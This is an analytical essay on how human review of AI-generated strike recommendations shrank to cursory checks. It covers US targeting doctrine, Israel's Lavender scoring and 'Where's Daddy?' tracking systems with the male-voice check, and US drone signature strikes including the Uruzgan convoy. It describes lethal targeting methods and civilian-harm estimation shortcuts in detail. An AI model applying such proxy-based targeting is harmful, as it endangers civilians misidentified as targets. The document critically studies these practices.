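# When human review of AI strike recommendations shrinks to one easy check

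## How a target is proposed, reviewed and approved

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what and whom to attack and match a weapon to each choice. A proposal to attack used to begin with a person, such as a scout, a pilot or an analyst studying photographs. Over the past twenty-five years, proposals have increasingly come from data, such as drone video and phone records, and lately from software that scores people and places by how closely they resemble known targets. Militaries that work this way say that a human reviews each recommendation before anyone fires. The value of that assurance depends on what the reviewer checks. In several campaigns, reviewers confirmed one attribute, for instance that the person was a man, and approved the attack on that basis.

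The United States carried out its first drone strike in Afghanistan in October 2001 and its first in Yemen in November 2002, according to Zenko, in *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*. Drone strikes followed in Pakistan from 2004 and in Somalia from 2011. Israel's campaign in Gaza began in October 2023, and the US campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. The older American cases mostly involved human analysts working from video and phone metadata (records of which phone contacted which, when and from where), not modern AI. They are relevant to the newer cases because reviewers had much the same problem of deciding whether the data had correctly identified a stranger as a target.

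### One strike, stage by stage

Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian casualties, illustrates the process with a fictional strike in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*. An unnamed army is watching a town across the border, and its software has flagged twelve sites for unusual activity in a month. One is a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Airwars wrote the story as a warning, so it is not evidence of how often such things happen. The story can be compared with the official procedure in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's statement of US targeting doctrine.

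**Data collection.** The fictional army tracks every phone that enters the site and automatically intercepts and translates its messages. Real armies began using software at this stage because they had more data than their staff could look at. The Pentagon's main targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, according to a guide by the Washington think tank CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Computer-vision models search live drone and satellite images for possible targets and put a yellow box around each. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the programme, recalled that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it.

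**Nomination.** Someone carries a phone into the community centre and sends a text, which the software translates as "launching soon". Registration records link the phone to Christo, a 30-year-old man. A scoring system rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, and it classes everyone who scores seven or above as a member. This makes Christo an *automated recommendation*, which is a person, vehicle or place that software proposes for attack after scoring or matching data. The software that proposed him is a *decision-support system*, which gathers data and suggests targets or actions for a human to accept or reject. Maven acts as one when it ranks the aircraft available for a strike.

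Christo's score is based on *proxies*, which are easily observed attributes that stand in for the fact that matters. For example, having phoned six soldiers stands in for being a soldier, though a soldier's brother may have made the same calls. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes the real counterpart, in which software marks someone as a potential target because his daily movements and habits correlate with those of people already under suspicion.

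US doctrine provides for two kinds of target review. Validation is routine and checks each candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Vetting, which brings in the intelligence agencies, is optional. Commanders request it only for targets that they already think their staff may have mischaracterised, and they do not have to follow the agencies' assessments. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and take effort away from the riskiest cases.

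Christo's analyst has three minutes. He cannot read the dialect and the duty translator is away. He looks at some social media posts, a list of contacts and three sightings near a military base. He then confirms the score without reading the rest of the file.

If Christo is a schoolteacher, he is a *false positive*, a person or place that is recommended for attack but is not a lawful target. *Precision* is the share of recommendations that are correct. If software recommends 200 people and 170 of them are lawful targets, its precision is 85 per cent, and the reviewer's job is to find the 30 false positives.

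**Estimate of civilian harm.** Planners choose a weapon and estimate who and what else it would hit. They also check the no-strike list, which includes hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places. A standard method produces casualty figures, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow decisions based on those figures alone. Cases above a set level of concern go to the secretary of defense or the president. Blanchard and Bruun report suggestions that software could improve these estimates by mapping critical infrastructure.

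**Approval.** For a planned attack, the commander approves a ranked list of targets. Targets that turn up during the current day's operations go through a faster process called dynamic targeting, and according to the doctrine, staff may know less about them when the attack comes. When one aircraft carries both the camera and the missile, most of the steps can happen almost simultaneously, and coordination and approval are much shorter. Christo's case goes through the faster process, and his army's commanders approve it quickly because, according to the file, the threat is imminent.

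**Attack.** A drone finds the trucks, and its software labels the four people loading them as military-aged males based on their size and gait. The label has no legal standing. On Maven, an operator can compare aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, then send the order from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

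**Assessment afterwards.** Analysts confirm that the weapon hit and make a first estimate of the damage, partly to decide whether to attack again. This assessment checks how the weapon performed, so a missile that hits where the crew aimed it passes even if it kills the wrong man. Finding out who died takes a separate inquiry. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon had cut key civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up this work.

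Software is now used in nearly every stage and makes the process much faster. CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as they could have managed before it. In earlier exercises, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The CSIS guide, which draws partly on documents from Maven's main contractor, Palantir, concludes that targeting can be this fast without becoming less rigorous. Its figures cannot support that conclusion, because they count targets and staff but not mistakes. Outsiders also know little about the details. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that Maven helped to pick priority targets and the weapons to use on them, while Chatham House's *The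 Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear how, and how much, the military was using it there.

### What the reviewer has to decide

The law of war puts its duties on people. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, told the United Nations in 2025 that those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, whatever tools they use. The reviewer must therefore decide whether the target is lawful, how to handle doubt, and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

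An object is a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school that soldiers have occupied can qualify, but it may stop qualifying once they leave. Whether a person is a lawful target depends on status or conduct. A state's soldiers can be targeted because they belong to its armed forces. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in hostilities.

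Members of armed groups that are not armies are hard to identify, and such groups are the opponents in most of the campaigns where the one-attribute check appeared. Their members often live among civilians and wear no uniform, and, as the Reiss Center on Law and Security at New York University explains, no domestic law gives them a formal status comparable to a soldier's. An attacker has to infer membership from other evidence, such as the functions a person performs for the group. Most of that evidence is not visible on camera, which is why attackers are tempted to rely on proxies.

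Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, is the main treaty text on doubt about whether a target is civilian. Article 50(1) requires an attacker who is unsure about a person to treat that person as a civilian, and Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes. The Pentagon long resisted such a presumption. Its 2015 Law of War Manual quoted both articles but denied that the presumption was part of customary law, which binds states regardless of treaties, as the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts. In July 2023, the Pentagon revised the manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

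Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in the Department of Defense announcement that the new edition brought "greater clarity". Some of the lawyers who had to apply it disagreed. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a former adviser to commanders objected that targeting almost always involves doubt and that nobody had specified how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, also found that the changes created confusion about implementation. The lack of a specified threshold matters less for the thinnest reviews. If an analyst has learned only that a phone's owner is male, which is true of roughly half the civilians in the area, the presumption still stands on any sensible threshold.

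The last test is proportionality, which requires that the civilian harm an attacker expects not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Any mistake about the target carries over into this comparison. If Christo is a schoolteacher, killing him brings no military advantage and he should be counted among the civilians harmed, however carefully the attacker estimated the harm to his neighbours.

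*Positive identification* is the standard that soldiers apply at the moment of attack. US rules of engagement have commonly defined it as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is lawful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define it more technically, as identification based on observing and analysing a target's characteristics by eye, by electronic signals or by transponders that tell friend from foe. This works well for a tank, whose characteristics show what it is. But a crew can be quite sure that a man in ordinary clothes is the man in the file without knowing whether the file is accurate.

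Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of states that "treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment". Christo's score of seven out of ten measures how much his data resemble other people's, so it can't replace a legal assessment of what he does.

### Named people and signatures

For some strikes, intelligence officers have a file on a particular person, and the reviewer must establish that the man on the screen is that person. In a *signature strike*, the attackers do not know the names of the people they are watching and select them because their behaviour or associates fit a profile. Zenko dates the practice in Pakistan to early 2008. In February 2008, *The New York Times* reported that American operators no longer had to confirm a suspected militant leader's identity. They could strike convoys that looked like those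 of Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, as long as they judged the risk to civilians to be low.

A strike on a named person can go wrong because someone else is carrying his phone or because his file was mistaken. With a signature strike, the risk is that innocent people also fit the profile, and watching them for longer may only confirm that they fit it.

Scoring software makes this distinction less clear. It can search a whole population for a pattern and return a list of names, so its output looks like a set of files on known individuals. Christo has a name and a phone number, but the software picked him out because he fit a pattern. Lavender, one of the systems Israel used in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations, is ambiguous in the same way.

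### Present, approving, able to detect an error

When officials say that a human is involved, they may mean any of three things. The weakest is that a human is present. Blanchard and Bruun note that the American Patriot air-defence missile system has an automatic mode, in which it engages its chosen target without a decision from the operator at the console.

A system may also require human approval before anything launches, as the Patriot does in manual mode. Commanders usually promise this kind of control. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He added that AI tools can cut to seconds work that once took hours or even days.

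To detect an error, a reviewer needs some evidence that does not simply repeat the recommendation, the knowledge to interpret it, enough time, and the standing to refuse. Christo's analyst was present and gave his approval, but if the software had mistranslated "launching soon", he could not have known.

Most diplomatic argument over military AI has concerned weapons that fire without a human decision, and Dorsey and Bo (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision-support systems have had little attention by comparison. Yet the reviewer matters most with these systems, because their mistakes harm nobody until a person believes them and acts on them, whereas an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore want safeguards to concentrate on whether users can challenge,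 correct or disregard the software's output, and they warn that the human may otherwise become a "passive approver". A log of approvals will not show whether that has happened, because a reviewer who tested the evidence and one who glanced at it leave the same entry. The recommendations that reviewers turned down, and their reasons, are much better evidence of how they review.

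## The twenty-second check on Lavender's recommendations in Gaza

The most detailed account of a review that shrank in this way comes from Gaza. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) reported what six Israeli intelligence officers said about using AI to choose people for assassination. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published the investigation on 3 April 2024 with its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. All six officers had served in the war, had first-hand experience of the software, and spoke anonymously. The article identifies the senior officer who said most about the review only as B.

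*‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) covered the same testimony in *The Guardian* that day. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper, so *The Guardian*'s report is not independent confirmation.

### The older procedure

Before this war, the army used the term "human target" for a senior fighter it was prepared to kill at home, even with civilians nearby. Such strikes often killed the man's family too, so the army chose these targets carefully. In a long process the army calls "incrimination", an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and contact details, and then establish that he was at home at that moment. The list held only a few dozen names, so staff could work through it one person at a time.

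The Washington Post described similarly demanding rules in December 2024, after interviewing more than a dozen people who knew the army's systems. Analysts had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources before anything entered the target bank, the army's standing list of people and places to attack. They also had to keep the information current. A senior officer and a military lawyer then validated each proposed target. Reviewers under those rules had evidence beyond the nomination itself.

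After Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. The list grew from dozens to tens of thousands. B. said the army did not know who the junior men were because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. The army could not incriminate so many people by hand, so it used software.

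### How Lavender rated people

Lavender analyzes data that Israeli surveillance has collected on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. According to Abraham, it rates almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The army supplies data on known members of both groups. The software learns which features they share, then searches everyone else's data for them. People with several of these features get a high rating, and those rated above the army's threshold become potential targets.

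A serving officer known only as Colonel Yoav had outlined much the same method in a lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023. He ran the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, and Abraham obtained the slides and footage of the lecture. The colonel said that the system detected "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold. He said the unit first used the system in the fighting of May 2021, when it helped identify commanders of Hamas missile squads.

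Abraham took his examples of features from a 2021 book that Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, wrote under a pen name. They include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address frequently. The book does not mention Lavender, but people familiar with Lavender later told The Washington Post that these features raised a person's score, as did appearing by name in Hamas files. All of these are indirect signs of militancy, and a new phone or address was a poor one in a war that displaced almost everyone in Gaza.

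The army's choice of training data made some civilians more likely to score highly. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists told Abraham that they trained it partly on data about employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. Software trained on rescue workers' phone habits will flag other people with the same habits, many of whom will be civilians.

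B. said that on days when the army ran out of targets with a sufficient rating, it attacked people with lower ones. The number of potential targets changed all the time, he said, depending on where the army "set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". With a broad definition, the software marked police officers and civil defence staff as potential targets. The system generated 37,000 potential targets at its peak, so that figure counts the people above the threshold at its most permissive. It is not a fixed list, as many later accounts have treated it, nor an estimate of Hamas's strength or a count of the people Israel attacked.

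### The manual sample

For roughly the first two weeks of the war, intelligence staff used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. They then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it had correctly identified a Hamas affiliation in 90 per cent of cases. Because of that result, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. The sources told Abraham that from then on they effectively had to treat its recommendations as orders. They did not have to find out why the software had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

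The test was reasonable. A random sample of that size can estimate an error rate to within a few percentage points, and many organisations adopt software after testing it less. But it is unclear what the checkers counted as a correct answer. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting from it, so a policeman on its payroll could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. Abraham gives the result as accuracy about affiliation, but elsewhere describes the remaining 10 per cent as people outside the military wing. If the checkers counted any affiliation with Hamas as correct, the share of lawful targets was below 90 per cent. One officer found the boundary vague even for a human, and asked whether it included someone who helped Hamas without a salary, or someone who had left.

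The result also applied only to the threshold in force when the staff drew the sample. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, which would normally reduce precision. Abraham's sources don't mention anyone repeating the test. A check of names also couldn't show who would be carrying each phone on the night of the attack.

### Why the reviewer listened for a man's voice

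B. said that reviewers at first checked the machine's output for mistakes. As it kept "getting it right" most of the time, they came to rely on it, until they checked only that the target was a man. This was a *one-attribute check*, a human review that confirms only a single proxy.

The army had reviewers check the target's sex because the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks. If a recommended target was a woman, the software had probably made a mistake. A reviewer could find out by listening to the target's voice, and B. said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. If the voice was a man's, B. had permission to bomb, subject to the estimate of civilian harm. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, dealt with dozens a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

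A woman's voice was good evidence of an error, such as a man having handed his phone to his wife. But a man's voice was hardly any evidence that the recommendation was correct, because the check could not detect what B. described as the most common mistake, in which the target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". The army would then bomb that person in his house with his family, which B. said happened often.

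The officers listed other mistakes that listening to a target's voice could not catch. Lavender sometimes flagged militants' relatives, or police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled a militant's. It also flagged people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. One source said it also marked some minors. Operatives were normally over 17, the source said, "but that was not a condition". According to the sources, there was no procedure for detecting when Lavender had marked a civilian man in error.

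The army had also automated much of the remaining step, estimating civilian harm. Software took the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house of ten counted as a house of five, and nobody watched the house to check. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target in the first weeks, though B. recalled that the limit dropped to five for a time.

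A soldier told The Washington Post about a similar shortcut. His unit had to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower and divided by the number of people thought to live in the district. A building showed green if the estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less, which was low enough to pass the case to a commander. The formula missed anyone whose phone was off and children who had no phone.

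### "Where's Daddy?"

Lavender recommended people for the army to attack but not where to attack them. The army's surveillance systems could link almost everyone in Gaza to a family home, and several tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", followed thousands of people at once. When a tracked person entered his house, the program alerted an officer, who marked the house for bombing. The officers told Abraham that the army attacked people at home largely because they were easier to find there than during military activity.

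At first the trackers followed several thousand people, including Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank crews and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One source said the army later added everyone Lavender had marked. Relatively junior officers could add people. One recalled adding about 1,200 on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He came to see this as a serious decision.

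The trackers added another source of error, because hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. One source described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Three sources had witnessed a strike on a home when the intended target was not there. Officers did not always recheck the target's location before the attack. Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed Lavender, "Where's Daddy?" and two other Israeli tools, and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

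In earlier wars, intelligence staff followed up such strikes by listening to the phone calls of bereaved relatives, which told them whether the target had died and how many civilians were killed with him. The sources said the army abolished this step for junior targets to save time. The air force reported whether the building had blown up, and the officers moved on. The army gave up the evidence it could have used to check whether Lavender was still as accurate as it had been in the sample.

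The officers disagreed about how long this lasted. E. said that the army bombed junior men en masse for only the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save munitions. That account is hard to reconcile with the blanket approval, which came about two weeks into the war, or with the source who said that the tracking list expanded when Israeli brigades entered Gaza a few weeks after the war began. If E. is right, either the army struck few people under the blanket approval or the cursory checks began before it. By April 2024, according to the sources, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets to bomb in their homes, partly because of American pressure.

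### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published its response to *The Guardian* on its own website. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict who might be one. It said Lavender was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" to keep information on members of armed groups up to date, and was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF also said that information systems were only tools for analysts, whose directives required them to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the IDF's own additional restrictions.

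In the rest of the statement, the IDF addressed the strikes themselves. It said that its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target, and that it does not attack when the expected harm is excessive. It said commanders make that judgement from what they know before the strike. It also said that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, and that its policy on this had not changed during the war. It described unguided bombs as standard weapons that trained pilots can drop precisely, and said that most of the munitions it used were guided. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields, said that it investigates exceptional incidents, and rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

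The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) opens with a line in which the IDF called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and said that others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and the law. The website version lacks this line. A spokesperson told +972 that the tools merely assist officers in the process of incrimination, and that an analyst must "in any case" examine each target independently.

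Much of this reply is about rules, whereas the officers were talking about what they did. An army can have a directive that requires independent examination while its analysts spend 20 seconds checking a voice. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observed that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. In November 2023, the IDF had acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets "at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

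The reply is weakest where it denies that any system predicts who is a terrorist. Colonel Yoav had told an audience that his unit ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants, and three people familiar with Lavender told The Washington Post that it scores each person's likelihood of belonging to a militant group. Calling the result a database does not change the score's purpose. The claim that Lavender was not a list of people eligible for attack is more defensible, because even on the officers' account a reviewer had to approve each name. The main disagreement is about what that approval involved.

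### Seconds, minutes or hours

In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of how West Point cadets use advice from software, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) wrote that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They cited the December 2024 investigation by The Washington Post.

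That investigation partly supports them on timing. It reported that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommended target, but also that the evidence they needed fell steeply. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. Another person, who considered halving the work acceptable in a war, said "they sometimes cut all the work" and that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

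So the article that Kahn and colleagues cited against the 20-second account contains another report of the 20-second check. The times are easier to reconcile than the footnote implies. B. said that he chose to spend 20 seconds, which is long enough to listen for a man's voice. He did not say that anyone had set him a limit. The range of three minutes to five hours covers recommendations from both Lavender and the Gospel, the army's system for proposing buildings. Practice may also have varied between units, and from week to week within a unit. The point about commanders' confidence does not contradict Abraham, since his sources said that the army knew about the 10 per cent error rate and accepted it.

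Kahn and colleagues are right that 20 seconds should not be taken as the normal length of an Israeli targeting review, because the figure is one officer's estimate of his own routine. But a minimum of three minutes is not reassuring. Airwars gave its fictional analyst three minutes, and the analyst confirmed Christo's score without reading most of the file.

The Washington Post also described a check that Abraham did not mention. The army obtained real-time photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. Units that did this could have detected that the wrong man had the phone, which the voice check could not do. The soldier said the matches seemed accurate, but some of his colleagues worried that nobody was confirming that the people were still active members.

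Senior commanders also could not easily make up for a cursory review lower down. Former officials told the newspaper that intelligence reports did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One doubted that the people who prepared the reports always knew which it was. An internal audit had found that some of the army's Arabic-language software failed to understand key slang.

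### Testimony from 2026

More soldiers have spoken since. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, described three years of interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, for a documentary that opened at the Venice film festival that September. The title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They wrote that in many cases the target turned out not to have been in the house, which fits the earlier testimony about "Where's Daddy?". But they had already published some of this testimony in articles, so not all 24 are new witnesses. Overton (2026), in *What the film NAZA reveals about Israel’s bombing of Gaza*, also separated what the film added from what was already known.

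The film's directors argue that the army killed civilians intentionally and that the presence of a target was often incidental. One officer told them of hundreds of cases in which he knew a family was at home for the evening, with the television on or a baby crying, and cleared the strike anyway. If the directors are right, the army was not trying to spare civilians, so the quick check that a target was male was not a safeguard that weakened under pressure. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) makes the related argument that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

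Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, argues that the film misrepresents a system designed to minimise casualties, and doubts that its witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. It is reasonable to raise that doubt when an intelligence officer talks about policy, but it is weaker against B.'s account of the male check, because B. was describing his own work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Almost no one has seen NAZA* reported that Israel condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it, so that early condemnation is weak evidence about particular testimony.

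Legal findings do not establish how reviewers checked Lavender's recommendations. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the German site netzpolitik.org interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found Lavender in violation of international humanitarian law. That finding is only as reliable as the account of Lavender it is based on. A UN commission has described Israel's campaign as genocide, but that judgement concerns the campaign as a whole, not how analysts handled each name.

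### How firm the account is

The main claims about the review differ a good deal in their support.

| Claim | Support | IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| Software rated people by their likeness to known militants | Colonel Yoav's lecture; Abraham's sources; three people who spoke to The Washington Post | Denied; Lavender is a database |
| The army reduced the evidence that reviewers needed | Abraham's sources; two people who spoke to The Washington Post | Directives require independent examination |
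| At times reviewers confirmed only that the target was male | Abraham's sources; one person who spoke to The Washington Post | Directives require independent examination |
| A manual sample found 90 per cent accuracy | Abraham's sources | Not addressed in its reply |
| The check took about 20 seconds | B. | Not addressed in its reply |
| Passed-on phones caused most of the errors | B. | Not addressed in its reply |

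Only the software's rating of people is established, because a serving commander described it to an audience and several later sources agree. The claim that reviewers checked only whether the target was male has good support, but from unnamed sources. Two news organisations reported it eight months apart, and the same person may have spoken to both. B. had no obvious reason to invent it, since he defended the statistical method and said he trusted it more than a grieving soldier's judgement. The 90 per cent figure is less well supported, and the 20-second figure and the share of errors due to passed-on phones come from B. alone.

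The number of strikes that followed a check only that the target was male is still disputed, as are the units involved and how many weeks the practice lasted. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, concluded that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to them. The most useful records would be the results of the sample, the time analysts spent on each approval, and the names of any men they rejected.

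## Men, phones and cars as proxies in US drone campaigns

The Israeli reviewers who listened for a man's voice were using a shortcut that American forces had used since at least the Vietnam War. Colin Powell, an Army officer in Vietnam, recalled in his memoir that soldiers called a suspicious-looking peasant a MAM, short for military-age male. A helicopter pilot would fire in front of him, and if he moved, the crew took that as evidence of hostile intent and aimed the next burst at him. Zenko, who quotes the passage, notes that officials use the term routinely although US military doctrine does not define it.

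Drone crews could watch people for far longer than those helicopter crews could, but they still had to identify them from camera images or antenna signals. In the campaigns after 2001, they and the analysts who supported them often settled for knowing that someone was a man, that a certain phone was at a certain spot, or that a car matched a description.

### Men in suspicious company

In February 2002, a CIA drone killed three men near Zhawar Kili in eastern Afghanistan. According to Type Investigations (2013), some reports suggest that the Americans thought one of them might be Osama bin Laden because of his height. A Pentagon spokesperson said, "We do not know yet exactly who it was." Later reports suggested that the three were civilians collecting scrap metal.

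The CIA had much better evidence in Yemen that November, when it killed Abu Ali al-Harithi, a planner in the al-Qaeda cell that bombed the USS Cole. An analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, had listened to tapes of al-Harithi for years and recognised his voice on an intercepted call from the back seat of a car. This check was far stronger than the one in Gaza because the analyst was listening for one particular man, but it identified only al-Harithi. The missile also killed five companions, including an American citizen who the CIA did not know was in the car. The strike had depended on the companions' sex, since the women in the group had got into a second vehicle and an unnamed US official said that otherwise "we wouldn't have fired".

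Signature strikes extended this reasoning to groups in which the CIA could not name anyone. The men were lawful targets only if they had a continuing combat role in an armed group or were taking a direct part in hostilities, and the CIA's analysts used observed behaviour as a proxy for this. *‘Military Age Males’ in US Drone Strikes*, by AOAV, a British charity that studies armed violence, lists travel, phone calls, location and sex among the characteristics used as evidence. In the summer of 2008, President Bush lowered the threshold for strikes in Pakistan. A Bush administration official told a reporter, "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

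Barack Obama inherited signature strikes and, according to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, at first authorised them without realising it. The CIA's deputy director then explained that the agency could see many military-age males associated with terrorist activity, "but we don't necessarily know who they are". Obama answered, "That's not good enough for me", but he allowed signature strikes to continue in Pakistan and in April 2012 authorised them in Yemen. Klaidman also reported that the CIA had renamed them "terrorist attack disruption strikes".

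Officials quoted anonymously in Zenko's *How Many Civilians Are Killed by U.S. Drones?* defended the method as simple logic, arguing that anyone in the company of a senior al-Qaeda figure, or in a place where terrorists are known to operate, is "probably up to no good". Company is some evidence, since a man who travels with a senior militant is more likely to be a militant than a man chosen at random, and al-Harithi did have bodyguards. Location is much weaker evidence, since most people in an area of terrorist activity simply live there. Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, said that one man's combatant was another man's "chump who went to a meeting". "Probably" is also a lower standard than the reasonable certainty that positive identification requires.

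The officials' logic is hard to test against the results. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, compiled the names of people reportedly killed by CIA drones in Pakistan. By AOAV's count, 607 of the 610 adults whose sex was known were men. This could have happened because the CIA aimed carefully at an almost entirely male militant force, or because it treated men as militants without much evidence. The administration's figures were of little help, because it reportedly counted dead men of military age as combatants unless later intelligence cleared them.

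### The convoy in Uruzgan

An attack in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province on 21 February 2010 is much better documented. The US military justified it as self-defence, and it was not a signature strike in the CIA's sense. Helicopters fired the missiles, but a Predator drone crew in Nevada supplied most of the information about the target. The *Los Angeles Times* obtained the official record of the crew's conversations under freedom of information law, and Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published it in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. In *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, Holder (2021) described the investigation files as the only public record of a drone crew's activities during a live operation.

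Before dawn, a US special forces team landed near the village of Khod with about 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for an explosives factory. Intercepted communications suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack them. The crew of an AC-130 gunship noticed vehicles a few miles to the north, heading towards the village. The controller who coordinated aircraft for the team replied that the vehicles were "bad" and that they would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage".

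The only connection between the vehicles and the intercepted messages was that both were in the same area. The travellers were shopkeepers, students, people seeking medical treatment and families visiting relatives. According to Holder, they were Hazaras, members of an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together in the dark for safety. They were speaking Dari, but investigators later determined that the people on the intercepted phones were speaking Pashto.

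The ground commander needed to know whether the people in the vehicles were about to attack his team. He could not see them, so he depended on the Predator crew and on video analysts in Florida, known as screeners. The drone's cameras could not show what the travellers intended, so the crew searched for weapons. When the infrared image showed a cold patch on the men's chests, the pilot concluded they were hiding rifles under their clothes. When they stopped to pray, a crew member said this was definitely the Taliban force. The crew could interpret almost anything, even the absence of a visible weapon, as evidence that the men were Taliban.

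The crew had more trouble with the children. At 5:37 a.m. a screener reported at least one child near a vehicle. The sensor operator, who controlled the drone's camera, swore and demanded a still image. The pilot asked why the screeners were so quick to report children but not rifles. A few minutes later he told the ground team about a possible rifle and "two possible children", although the screener had not said "possible". The crew also began to discuss whether the presence of children mattered. The sensor operator said that teenagers could fight, and the crew's intelligence coordinator agreed that anyone who picked up a weapon was a combatant.

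At 7:38 the pilot reported 21 military-age males, no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed they were about twelve, then suggested adolescents or teens, and the pilot radioed that they looked like early teens. A screener agreed on "adolescents". Two minutes after the pilot's first report, the controller said that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous". Nobody had got a better view of the children in the meantime. As Type Investigations quotes the later briefing, the pilot told the helicopter crews about roughly 21 military-age males and three rifles, and did not mention children.

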